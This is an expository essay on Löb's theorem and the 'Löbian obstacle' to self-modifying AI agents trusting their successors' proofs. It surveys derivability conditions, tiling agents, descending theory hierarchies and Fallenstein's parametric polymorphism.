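# How an AI agent can reason soundly about its own proofs and verified plans

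## How a formal theory can talk about its own proofs

An AI agent is a program that picks actions to reach a goal. One old idea for making such a program safe is to let it act only after it has proved that its plan will work. The agent starts with a precise description of its situation and searches for a proof that a given action leads to the goal. Such a proof covers every case that fits the description, including cases that nobody thought to test.

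The idea becomes difficult to apply when the agent has to reason about proofs it hasn't found yet. If it expects to keep working, it needs a reason now to trust its future proofs, and if it builds a second agent, it needs a reason to trust that agent's proofs too. Two programs that can read each other's code may each need to prove what the other will do. A language model that judges its own plans has a loosely similar problem, since it relies on an ability it can't fully inspect.

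Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that ordinary arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs, and that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. In *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), Martin Löb showed that such a theory can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can already prove.

### Theories, proofs and truth

A formal theory T is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in T is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that there must be an algorithm that recognises axioms and an algorithm that recognises correct uses of the rules. A small fixed program, called a proof checker, can therefore accept or reject any list of formulas as a proof without understanding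 what the formulas mean. When a proof of the sentence φ exists, logicians write T ⊢ φ, or "T proves φ".

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). It has a handful of axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Induction supplies one axiom for every property that the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine. The results below carry over to any theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and a useful theory of the pumps and doors an agent has to deal with would contain that much.

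T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless, because in standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. T is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but many consistent theories are unsound. For example, an agent given a floor plan of the wrong building may have a consistent theory that leads it into a wall.

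Checking a proof is easy, but finding one can be hard. A program can list all the proofs in PA one after another, and if φ has a proof, the program will eventually reach it. If φ has none, the program runs forever, and no algorithm can tell in general whether φ has a proof. So an agent that has searched for a long time without finding a proof has learned little about whether one exists.

### Turning proofs into numbers

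PA has symbols only for describing numbers, so it isn't obvious how a sentence of PA could be about proofs. Gödel's solution was to give each symbol a number, then combine the numbers for a string of symbols into one. For example, if "0" gets the number 1 and "=" gets 2, the formula "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be stored as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method turns a whole proof into a single, enormous number. The coding has to be a purely mechanical routine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* stresses, but its other details don't matter.

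Under such a code, "this list is a correct proof of that formula" becomes a relation between two numbers, much like "this number divides that one". Write Prf(n, φ) for "n is the code of a proof of φ". PA can settle every particular case: if n does code a proof of φ, PA proves Prf(n, φ), and if n doesn't, PA proves the negation. The provability predicate comes from putting "there is some number" in front:

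□φ means: there is a number n such that Prf(n, φ).

□φ is a sentence of arithmetic and can appear in the middle of a PA proof like any other sentence. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) emphasizes that □φ differs from PA ⊢ φ, which is a statement people make about PA from outside.

Having a proof of φ, knowing that a proof exists, and φ being true are three different things that are easy to confuse. An agent has a proof when it holds a list of formulas that passes the checker. It knows that a proof exists when it has established □φ, perhaps by an indirect argument that never produces the list. φ may be true whether or not anybody can prove it.

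An agent that has a proof of φ can easily establish □φ, because it can check the proof and note that one exists. Going from □φ to φ is harder. We can justify this step from outside PA, because PA is sound, so if it proves □φ, then some ordinary number codes a proof of φ, and φ is true. But PA can't in general prove that □φ implies φ, because its axioms hold in other structures besides the ordinary numbers. These larger structures, called "non-standard models", contain extra infinite elements after all the ordinary numbers. In some of them, an extra element satisfies the arithmetical definition of "codes a proof of φ" even though no finite list of formulas proves φ.

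### Three demands on a self-description

For an agent that reasons in T, the provability predicate is a self-model, meaning a description within T of what the agent can prove. Löb's theorem applies to any such description that meets three requirements, called the derivability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them for PA in the following order (some texts swap the last two).

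- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whatever the agent proves, it can prove that it proves.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Provability carries through implication: if the agent can prove that φ implies ψ, and can prove φ, then it can prove ψ, and T proves as much.
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. If φ is provable, then the fact that φ is provable is itself provable.

D1 and D3 look alike, but D1 is a fact about T from outside, and it applies only when there is an actual proof of φ. D3 is an implication that T proves, so the agent can use it even when it only supposes that φ is provable, as in "suppose I could prove φ; then I could also prove that I could".

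All three conditions hold for PA. D1 holds because PA can check the code number of the proof. D2 holds because one can lay two proofs end to end and add one more line. D3 takes the most work to prove, because it requires carrying out the whole argument for D1 inside PA. Löb's three conditions replaced a clumsier list that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939. Logicians have since studied how little the incompleteness theorems need. In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel (2021) used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs people write in it, to work out sufficient conditions for a logic that they left only partly specified.

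Meeting the derivability conditions neither guarantees nor requires that a provability predicate describe the agent's proofs accurately. For example, LessWrong's *provability predicate* points out that a formula true of everything, such as "x = x", meets the conditions trivially when used as the provability predicate. Such a predicate is useless because it describes the agent as able to prove every sentence.

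In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a modified predicate on which φ counts as provable when there is a proof of φ and no proof of not-φ with a smaller code number. If T is consistent, not-φ never has a proof when φ does, so the predicate still picks out exactly the sentences that T proves. Yet with "provable" read in Rosser's way, T can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable. T has a proof that 0 ≠ 1, with some code number m. Any proof of 0 = 1 with a code above m fails the requirement about smaller codes, and T can check one by one that no number up to m codes a proof of 0 = 1. This consistency proof depends on that requirement, so it is no evidence that T is free of contradictions. Rosser's predicate satisfies D1, so it must break at least one of the other two conditions. Similarly, an agent can have two descriptions of itself that agree on every case but support different conclusions about the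 agent as a whole.

### Sentences that refer to themselves

The proof of Löb's theorem needs a sentence that mentions its own provability. In ordinary language, a sentence can refer to itself with the word "this". Arithmetic has no such word, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* builds a substitute from the operation of filling in a blank.

Take a formula with a blank in it, say "x is even". Putting a number in the blank is a mechanical operation on text, and so, through the code, it is also an arithmetical operation on numbers. Nothing prevents the number that goes in the blank from being the code of the formula itself. Now choose any property A that arithmetic can express, and write the formula B(x): "the sentence that results from putting x in the blank of formula number x has property A". B is a formula like any other, so it has a code number. Call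 it k, and put k in B's blank. The result is a sentence, D, which amounts to "the sentence that results from putting k in the blank of formula number k has property A". But formula number k is B, and B with k in its blank is D. So T proves that D holds exactly when D has property A:

T ⊢ D ↔ A(D),

where the D inside the brackets stands for D's code number. Programmers use much the same trick to write a program that prints its own source code.

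The lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, which is enough for the proofs below. The two sides needn't mean the same thing, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on the common description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property A.

Gödel took "has no proof in T" for A, which gives a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would also prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, which is a contradiction. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G. In that case G is true, because it is equivalent to the statement that T doesn't prove it.

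In 1952 Leon Henkin raised the opposite question of whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, T ⊢ H ↔ □H. Neither answer leads to an obvious contradiction. Georg Kreisel soon noticed that the answer can be yes or no, depending on how one writes the provability predicate. Löb then showed that T proves H for every predicate that meets the derivability conditions. Henkin, as the journal's anonymous referee, contributed the general theorem that now carries Löb's name.

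### Löb's theorem, line by line

The theorem is that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. To prove it, we assume T ⊢ □φ → φ and use the diagonalization lemma to get a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". T proves every formula in the middle column below.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | diagonalization lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | left-to-right half of line 1 |
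| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | D1, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | D2, applied to line 3 |
| 5 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | D2 again |
| 6 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 8 | □L → □φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □L → φ | line 8 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 10 | L | line 9 and the right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 11 | □L | D1, applied to line 10 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

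Lines 1 to 8 do not use the assumption, and they hold for any φ, true or false. An agent could express them this way: "Suppose I could prove L. Then I could prove that I could prove L (D3). Since L is equivalent to 'if L is provable, then φ', I could also prove φ (D2)." So far, the agent has shown only that if L is provable, then φ is provable. Line 9 uses the assumption to get from "φ is provable" to φ, which gives "if L is provable, then φ". That statement is equivalent to L, so the agent has now proved L. L is therefore provable, and φ follows.

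The argument resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "If this sentence is true, then pigs fly" seems to prove by pure logic that pigs fly. In the paradox, the step from "φ is true" to φ needs no extra assumption. When provability replaces truth, the corresponding step, □φ → φ, has to be assumed, and by the theorem T proves it only for sentences φ that T already proves.

Henkin's question now takes one line. Half of H ↔ □H is □H → H, so T proves H.

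The whole argument also works inside T, which gives T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Adding this formula and D2 as axioms to the basic rules of logic gives a small system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. D3 follows from these, so it isn't needed as an axiom. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability using only □ and words like "and", "not" and "if". GL is decidable, although PA is not, so an algorithm can determine whether any formula of this kind is a theorem of GL, and therefore whether PA proves the general principle it expresses.

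### What T cannot prove about itself

Let ⊥ be a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ then expresses that T is consistent. In classical logic, "not X" is equivalent to "if X, then a contradiction", so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of φ, if T proves □⊥ → ⊥, then T proves ⊥. So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

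No theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, but that doesn't make its consistency unknowable. For example, Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936 by using a stronger form of induction than PA has.

A less famous consequence bears more directly on agents. An inconsistent theory proves everything, and T can prove that this holds of T. So if T could prove of even one sentence A that A has no proof in T, it could conclude that T is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem it would then be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore never proves of any sentence that the sentence is unprovable in T. An agent might spend a year looking for a proof that some plan is safe, and at no point could it prove in T that the search is hopeless, even if it is. (Proofs up to a fixed length are another matter, because T can go through all of them.)

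Most people would still want to give the agent something like the following: whatever you prove is true. In the language of T this can't be a single sentence, because Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't define truth for its own sentences. The nearest substitute is a collection of statements, one for each φ:

□φ → φ.

This is the soundness schema. Every instance of it is true for PA, and each seems hardly worth disputing, but T would be inconsistent if it proved them all. To see why, take φ to be the false sentence "91 is a prime number". T would prove "if it is provable that 91 is prime, then 91 is prime", so by Löb's theorem it would prove that 91 is prime. T also proves, by multiplication, that 91 = 7 × 13. It would therefore be inconsistent and prove every sentence. An agent that relied on T would find a proof that the bridge will hold and another that it will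 collapse. It would also find a proof of safety for every plan it was given.

Arbital's *Löb's theorem* generalizes the example of 91, stating that PA, if consistent, fails to prove □S → S whenever S is false, although every such sentence is true on the ordinary understanding of arithmetic. Strictly, consistency is enough only where PA can refute S, as it can with 91. For other false sentences, the claim requires PA to be sound.

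T proves only the instances where φ is already a theorem. These are trivial, since a proof of φ immediately gives a proof of "if X, then φ" for any X, and they don't help T prove φ. Someone outside PA can add the schema for PA as new axioms, which gives a stronger theory that is still sound. But the new axioms cover only proofs in PA, and the stronger theory has no such schema for its own proofs.

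This makes provability a poor stand-in for knowledge. Many logics of knowledge have the axiom "if one knows φ, then φ is true", but adding the corresponding axiom, □φ → φ, to GL produces a contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. An agent that reads □φ as "I know that φ" will therefore infer φ from □φ, which GL doesn't generally allow.

### Verified plans

The agent of the opening paragraphs follows one rule: do b only after proving that b leads to goal G. Here b may be a single action or a long sequence of them, and T contains a description of the world as well as arithmetic. In symbols, the agent carries out b only once it holds a proof, accepted by a proof checker, that

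T ⊢ b → G,

where b on the left stands for the sentence "the agent carries out b". A plan that comes with such a proof is a verified plan: under a stated model of the world, carrying it out meets a stated goal.

The proof checker examines only the steps from the stated model to the stated goal. It cannot check whether the model fits the world or whether the goal is what anyone wanted. Levine gives an example of each failure, though neither is specifically about verified plans. A delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the destination will set the pizza down in traffic, even with a flawless proof that its route ends at the marked spot. A tool for proving inequalities can return a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind. Both problems are serious, and neither depends on Löb's theorem.

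Löb's theorem causes a different problem when the plan contains further planning. Suppose b includes the instruction "tomorrow, carry out whatever plan you have by then proved to reach G". Today the agent doesn't know which plan that will be. Call it c. The agent can infer from this instruction that c → G will have a proof, written □(c → G). But to approve b it needs c → G itself, and for a plan it hasn't yet seen, it can get from □(c → G) to c → G only by using the soundness schema.

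## An agent that builds a successor and must trust its proofs

The unseen plan c may also come from a different agent. An agent that hands its task to a successor has to approve plans it hasn't seen, so it again needs to get from "there will be a proof" to "the plan works". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this step in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, released the draft in June 2013 and announced it in *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013). The paper treats an AI that rewrites its own code as an agent that builds another agent that runs on the same machine. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors built on the same principles as itself, so that the design can repeat endlessly, like floor tiles.

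### Two registers

A small example shows where the parent gets stuck. Suppose two registers in a computer's memory start at 0, and the goal is to fill them with two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Success pays $20, leaving the registers unchanged pays nothing, and any other result costs $1,000. Writing a pair of numbers is therefore better than doing nothing only if the agent is more than 98% sure they are correct.

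The agents therefore change the registers only after proving that the result will be acceptable. A pair m, n is acceptable, written OK(m, n), if it has the right sum and product or if both numbers are still 0. OK(2, 6) is true, and OK(3, 5) is false because its product is 15 rather than 12.

The parent could solve this puzzle itself, but suppose it considers building a successor to do the job. The successor would reason in the same theory T and follow the same rule. The parent might argue as follows:

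1. The successor's program writes m and n only after its proof checker has accepted a proof of OK(m, n). (The parent learns this by reading the code.)
2. So if the successor writes m and n, then a proof of OK(m, n) exists, which is □OK(m, n).
3. So OK(m, n) is true.
4. If the successor never finds a proof, it leaves the registers at 0, which is also acceptable.
5. So building the successor leads to an acceptable result.

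Steps 1, 2 and 4 are facts about how a program runs, which T can prove. But step 3 uses □OK(m, n) → OK(m, n), an instance of the soundness schema. The parent needs such an instance for every pair the successor might write, because it doesn't know which pair that will be.

One of those pairs is 3, 5. If T proved □OK(3, 5) → OK(3, 5), then by Löb's theorem T would prove OK(3, 5). But T also proves that 3 × 5 = 15, so T would be inconsistent. The parent can't avoid this by showing that the successor will never write 3 and 5, because that would require proving that OK(3, 5) has no proof in T, and a consistent T never proves that any sentence is unprovable in T. So the parent can't complete step 3, and since it acts only on proofs, it doesn't build the successor. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

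If T is sound, the successor is safe and the parent has turned down a good option. But the parent can't rule out that T is inconsistent, in which case the successor could justify any action, as Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The parent already runs the same risk. If it found a proof of OK(3, 5) in T, it would write 3 and 5 immediately, because its rule doesn't require it to check that T is consistent. It relies on T for everything it does, but it can't approve an exact copy of itself that relies on T in the same way.

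The obstacle concerns only proofs that the parent hasn't seen. If the successor sends over each proof before touching the registers, the parent can run its own proof checker and approve the action. Or the parent can work out the answer first and build a successor that can write only 2 and 6. Both arrangements are sound, but in the first the successor has to wait for the parent at every step, and in the second it can do only what the parent has already thought of. Neither helps an agent that has to approve its own continued operation, because it can't check proofs it hasn't found yet.

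### Stronger theories for earlier agents

One imperfect solution is to give the parent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be the successor's theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀. A parent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T₀, because the schema supplies step 3. (For the registers, adding an axiom that T₀ is consistent would be enough. T₀ can refute every wrong pair by arithmetic, so a proof of a wrong pair would give a contradiction.) A designer can continue with T₂, which adds the schema for T₁, and so on.

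An agent that starts with T₅ can have five generations of successors, which reason in T₄, T₃, T₂, T₁ and T₀. The agent with T₀ can't approve any successor of this kind.

Each successor has to use a weaker theory than its parent. A parent that reasons in T can't approve a successor whose theory contains all of T and more, because every proof in T is also a proof in the larger theory. If the parent could show that everything provable in the larger theory is true, it could show the same for T, which Löb's theorem rules out. Two agents with different theories can't take turns as parent and successor either. If T proves the soundness schema for S, and S proves the schema for T, then T also proves that S proves the schema for T. The parent can then use the schema for S to conclude the schema for T, which Löb's theorem again rules out.

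Without the extra axioms, some theorems can no longer be proved. A standard example concerns the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster and the monster grows back copies of some of what remains. The player eventually wins, whatever the order of the cuts. For each height of hydra, PA proves that the player wins, and it also proves that such a proof exists for every height. But PA can't prove that the player beats every hydra. An agent whose theory adds "whatever PA proves is true" can prove this, provided that the new axioms cover statements about all numbers at once, but a successor that it builds to reason in PA can't.

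Starting the countdown from an infinite ordinal doesn't stop it from ending. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and the rest comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. Let T_ω be the theory that contains all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. A parent that reasons in T_ω can approve a successor in any Tₙ, but it has to pick a particular n. If it picks a million, a million more generations can follow. Starting at ω + 3 adds three generations before that choice, and starting at ω + ω lets the agents choose twice. The chain ends however large the starting ordinal is, because every non-empty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, and an endlessly decreasing sequence of labels wouldn't have one.

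This may be good enough for an agent that needs only a known number of rewrites. A designer who expected at most a billion rewrites could start with a billion levels, and the agent would not run out of them. But each successor would still be able to prove slightly less than its parent, and no parent could approve a successor with better axioms than its own, which is an awkward restriction on an agent meant to improve itself.

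### Whether the obstacle matters

One objection is that the agent has no problem even if all of this mathematics is correct. An agent that acts on its proofs already assumes that their conclusions are true of the registers. This assumption is a belief about how the symbols of T correspond to the world, and the agent holds it from outside T rather than proving it in T, much as people do sums every day without first proving that arithmetic is sound. A proof in T is equally good whoever finds it, so the same belief should cover the successor's proofs.

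This belief can help only if it influences the parent's decision to build a successor. Otherwise, the parent still acts only on proofs in T and still refuses. If the belief does influence the decision, the parent is acting on T plus the assumption that proofs in T are true, which is T₁ again, wherever in the program the assumption is stored. Such a parent can approve a successor that acts on plain proofs in T, but that successor lacks the belief and so can't approve a successor of its own. A successor that had the belief would be reasoning in something stronger than T, which the parent's belief doesn't cover. The objection is right that Löb's theorem doesn't forbid an agent to rely on an assumption it can't prove, and this may be enough for a designer who wants one round of delegation. But an unlimited chain of successors needs a different rule for action, which the objection doesn't supply.

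A more common complaint is that real agents aren't theorem provers. Yudkowsky grants this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that presented the draft for discussion, and calls the draft's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defends the work by analogy with chess. A program that plays perfectly given unlimited computing power is very different from Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But somebody who couldn't describe even the unlimited program would be too confused about chess to build a practical one. He adds that nobody can be certain the analogy holds.

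A commenter under the post argued that there were very many ways to model a self-improving AI and that, without a reason to favour this one, work on it was unlikely to bear on the AI that people would eventually build. Yudkowsky replied that an exact model, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it can't do. That is a reasonable defence of the paper as a first step, but it doesn't show that this particular obstacle will turn up in other designs. Today's leading AI systems are trained neural networks that don't choose their actions by searching for proofs in a fixed theory, so the commenter's guess about how AI would be built looks better so far.

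The positive case for proofs comes from what happens to small risks over a long series of changes. If an agent rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals, the goals survive the whole series with a probability of only about 37%. In an interview, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), the researcher Benja Fallenstein says that a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success. Ordinary testing can't establish a number that small. Proofs behave differently, because if the axioms are true, every correctly proved step is safe, and a billion steps add no more risk than one. (This applies to the program as written. Faulty hardware is a separate matter, which Fallenstein would handle with error correction and probability.)

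Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested approaching the same problem by starting with a martingale, a kind of random process, and correlating the failures so that their total probability stays bounded over very long periods. Fallenstein accepts that this is more flexible than a fixed limit on each step. But most steps would still need extreme confidence, and the agent can't learn by experiment how a rewrite will turn out once the AI is far more powerful than anything it can now simulate. Fallenstein concludes that formal proof is the only known way to get that confidence. I think this is the weakest part of the argument, or at least the part most dependent on its premise, because it matters only if we should plan for a billion unsupervised rewrites.

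People who verify software suggest that the parent choose a successor whose behaviour is easy to analyse. For example, the parent can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions, list which regions can lead to which, and check every path. This avoids the soundness schema because the parent reasons about what the successor does, not about whether its proofs are true. The method works well for the next program in the chain, but it is much harder to see how it could work for the millionth, which a far more capable agent will have designed on principles the first agent doesn't know. The first agent can say only something general about that program, such as "its builder approves only safe designs", and the obstacle arises in general reasoning of this kind.

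People seem to change themselves all the time without proving theorems first. Fallenstein replies that these changes are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and that a person who attempted a long series of deep changes by careful informal thought would probably fail. Nobody has tried, so predictions of either success or failure are conjecture.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also arises in the usual logics of knowledge and belief. These logics have versions of the three derivability conditions, with "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" in place of "T proves". Once they can also express sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem follows, and the standard assumptions about knowledge and belief become inconsistent. So an agent can face the obstacle without containing a theorem prover, as long as its model of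 its own beliefs satisfies the same conditions. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the Löbian obstacle, and much of the interest has moved to them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that results on trusting a successor covered only limited kinds of agent, such as "satisficers", which aim for a good-enough result, as the agents at the registers do. Abram Demski, who continued to work on tiling after most others had stopped, wrote in *seeking collaborators* (2024) that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". He now prefers probabilistic results, and would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than a safety condition for every action. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the obstacle among the formal limits on self-improvement, and replaces exact self-verification with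 approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

### What a repair has to achieve

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for logical agents, though they describe the underlying puzzles as only partly addressed. Making a parent agent approve its successor is easy if nothing else matters, but a satisfactory solution has to meet four demands at once.

1. **No countdown.** The agent can approve a successor whose theory is as strong as its own, and the successor can do the same, without limit.
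2. **Use of unseen proofs.** An agent that learns that a proof exists in its own theory can rely on the conclusion without seeing the proof. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, approaches such problems with a nonstandard formal system.
3. **No need to predict the successor.** The parent may prove something about all of the successor's possible actions at once, for example that it never writes to the registers without a proof. It shouldn't have to work out which action the successor will take, since a successor that the parent can predict in full is hardly more capable than the parent. The paper calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.
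4. **Continued safety.** The new rule still has to keep the agent from taking bad actions.

The last demand is easy to violate by accident. Suppose a designer notices that the parent gets stuck at □OK(m, n), and loosens the rule so that a proof of a proof will also do, or a proof of a proof of a proof, and so on. One way to write this is to define a new condition, Ψ(m, n), which holds if the pair is acceptable or if Ψ(m, n) is itself provable:

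Ψ(m, n) ↔ OK(m, n) ∨ □Ψ(m, n).

The agent may now write any pair for which it has proved Ψ. The parent no longer gets stuck, because □Ψ(m, n) → Ψ(m, n) follows from the definition. But by Löb's theorem, T then proves Ψ(m, n) for every pair, much as it proves Henkin's sentence. That includes Ψ(3, 5), so the agent may write 3 and 5 and lose $1,000.

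## Three constructions that let the chain of successors continue

A designer who wants an endless chain of successors cannot give an agent the full soundness schema for its own theory. Marcello Herreshoff's solution gives each agent the schema for its successor's theory, which differs slightly from its own. Benja Fallenstein's solution uses one theory for every agent, but a proof in that theory only lets an agent conclude a slightly weaker statement than the one proved. James Payor keeps the theory unchanged and changes what the parent has to prove about its successor.

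### Descending trust

The countdown from T₅ ends at T₀, so an obvious fix is to have no last theory. Let the first agent reason in W₀, its successor in W₁, and so on without end. The axioms of Wₙ are those of PA plus, for every φ,

if Wₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

Every agent can then approve its successor. The definition looks circular because W₀ depends on W₁, which depends on W₂, and so on without end. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

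Every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. To see why, let E be the sentence "at least one of W₀, W₁, W₂, … is consistent".

1. For every m, W_m proves that W_{m+1} is consistent. (Put a contradiction in place of φ.) So W_m proves E.
2. Suppose E is true. Then some W_m is consistent. It contains PA and proves E, so PA plus E is consistent.
3. PA can carry out both of these steps, so PA plus E proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA plus E is inconsistent.
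4. So PA proves that E is false. PA is sound, so none of the theories is consistent.

The argument needs PA to prove step 1 for every m at once. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with showing that this requirement matters. A program can list an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. But if PA can prove that this pattern holds for the whole sequence, the theories can't all be consistent.

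Herreshoff's construction uses this gap. It involves Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for mathematics that is much stronger than PA. The axioms of Wₙ are now those of PA plus, for every φ,

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then: if Wₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

PA can prove or refute the condition for any particular n. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every n. Each Wₙ then still proves the whole schema for Wₙ₊₁, so each agent can approve the next. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for all n, because that would be equivalent to proving that ZF is consistent. Step 1 of the collapse therefore fails.

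The proof that these new theories are consistent starts by supposing that ZF is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that codes a contradiction in ZF. The condition in Wₙ fails, so its extra axioms add nothing, and Wₙ proves only what PA proves. Wₙ₋₁ is then PA plus the schema for PA, Wₙ₋₂ is PA plus the schema for Wₙ₋₁, and so on up to W₀. This is the earlier countdown with n levels, and ZF can prove that all of its theories are consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then W₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if W₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

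If W₀ really were inconsistent, ZF would prove that it is, and from that would prove ZF's own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can do so only if it is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, W₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because if Wₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Wₙ would prove both that Wₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

However, the theories are unsound. Each proves that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. The argument starts by adding the axiom "ZF is consistent" to every Wₙ. The condition now holds at every step, and PA can prove that it does. Each enlarged theory also proves that the next enlarged theory is consistent. (Otherwise Wₙ₊₁ would prove that ZF is inconsistent, and by the schema this would be true, contrary to the added axiom.) The collapse argument therefore applies, and all the enlarged theories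 are inconsistent. But if adding a sentence to a theory produces a contradiction, the theory already proves that the sentence is false. So W₀ proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, and it also proves of each particular number that it doesn't code one.

The defect that gives an agent a false belief about set theory can also ruin an ordinary goal, such as ensuring that somebody eventually presses a button. Each agent can press the button now or leave the job to a successor, and it builds the successor whenever it can prove that this will work. The agent in Wₙ reasons that its successor will either press the button or act on a proof in Wₙ₊₁ that somebody will. It concludes that somebody will press the button in either case, so it builds the successor. Every later agent does the same, and nobody ever presses the button. Nate Soares and *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric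 polymorphism* both discuss this problem as the "procrastination paradox".

Whatever condition the theories use, a designer has to give up either soundness or part of the schema. Łełyk and Walsh report a theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh about 2-consistency, a property that lies between consistency and full soundness. The theorem states that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Every sound theory is 2-consistent, and the full schema (in the form that covers statements about all numbers at once) implies 2-consistency. So no program can list an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the full schema for the next.

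In December 2013 Fallenstein and Paul Christiano gave up part of the schema. Fallenstein describes their version in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. In it, Wₙ has a single extra axiom: if n doesn't code a contradiction in set theory, then Wₙ₊₁ is consistent. The theories are consistent by much the same argument as before. They are also sound, because the extra axiom is true.

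For some goals, it is enough to know that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose Wₙ₊₁ proved "the tank never overflows", but the tank did overflow at some minute. If a computation can check what happens at each minute, Wₙ₊₁ could also prove that the tank overflowed at that minute, so it would be inconsistent. Any statement of the form "all numbers pass this check" that a consistent theory proves is therefore true. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world". The button goal has the form "some number passes this check", and a consistent theory can prove a false statement of that form.

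Each successor's theory is still slightly weaker than its parent's, since Wₙ proves that Wₙ₊₁ is consistent and Wₙ₊₁ can't prove this about itself. Fallenstein shows that the loss is limited when strength is measured by a theory's "proof-theoretic ordinal", a common measure. This ordinal never rises along the sequence and can't fall forever, so it stops changing after finitely many generations.

### Parametric polymorphism

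Fallenstein's other construction avoids even this loss by giving every agent the same theory, T_κ. This is PA with one new symbol, κ, which stands for some whole number that the theory doesn't specify. For every formula φ(κ), T_κ has the axiom:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

A proof about κ therefore supports a conclusion about κ − 1. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function is one piece of code that works for many types of data, just as one proof here works for every value of κ.

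It isn't obvious that Löb's theorem allows this, since T_κ refers to its own proofs. If φ is "91 is prime", which doesn't mention κ, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0 and T_κ proves that 91 is prime, then 91 is prime". If T_κ could prove κ > 0, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that 91 is prime, which is false. But it can't prove κ > 0. Putting the condition inside the sentence doesn't help either. If φ(κ) is "if κ > 0, then 91 is prime", then from a proof of φ(κ) the axiom gives only the weaker sentence "if κ > 1, then 91 is prime". Löb's theorem applies only if the axiom gives back the same sentence, and here each use of the axiom raises the bound on κ by one.

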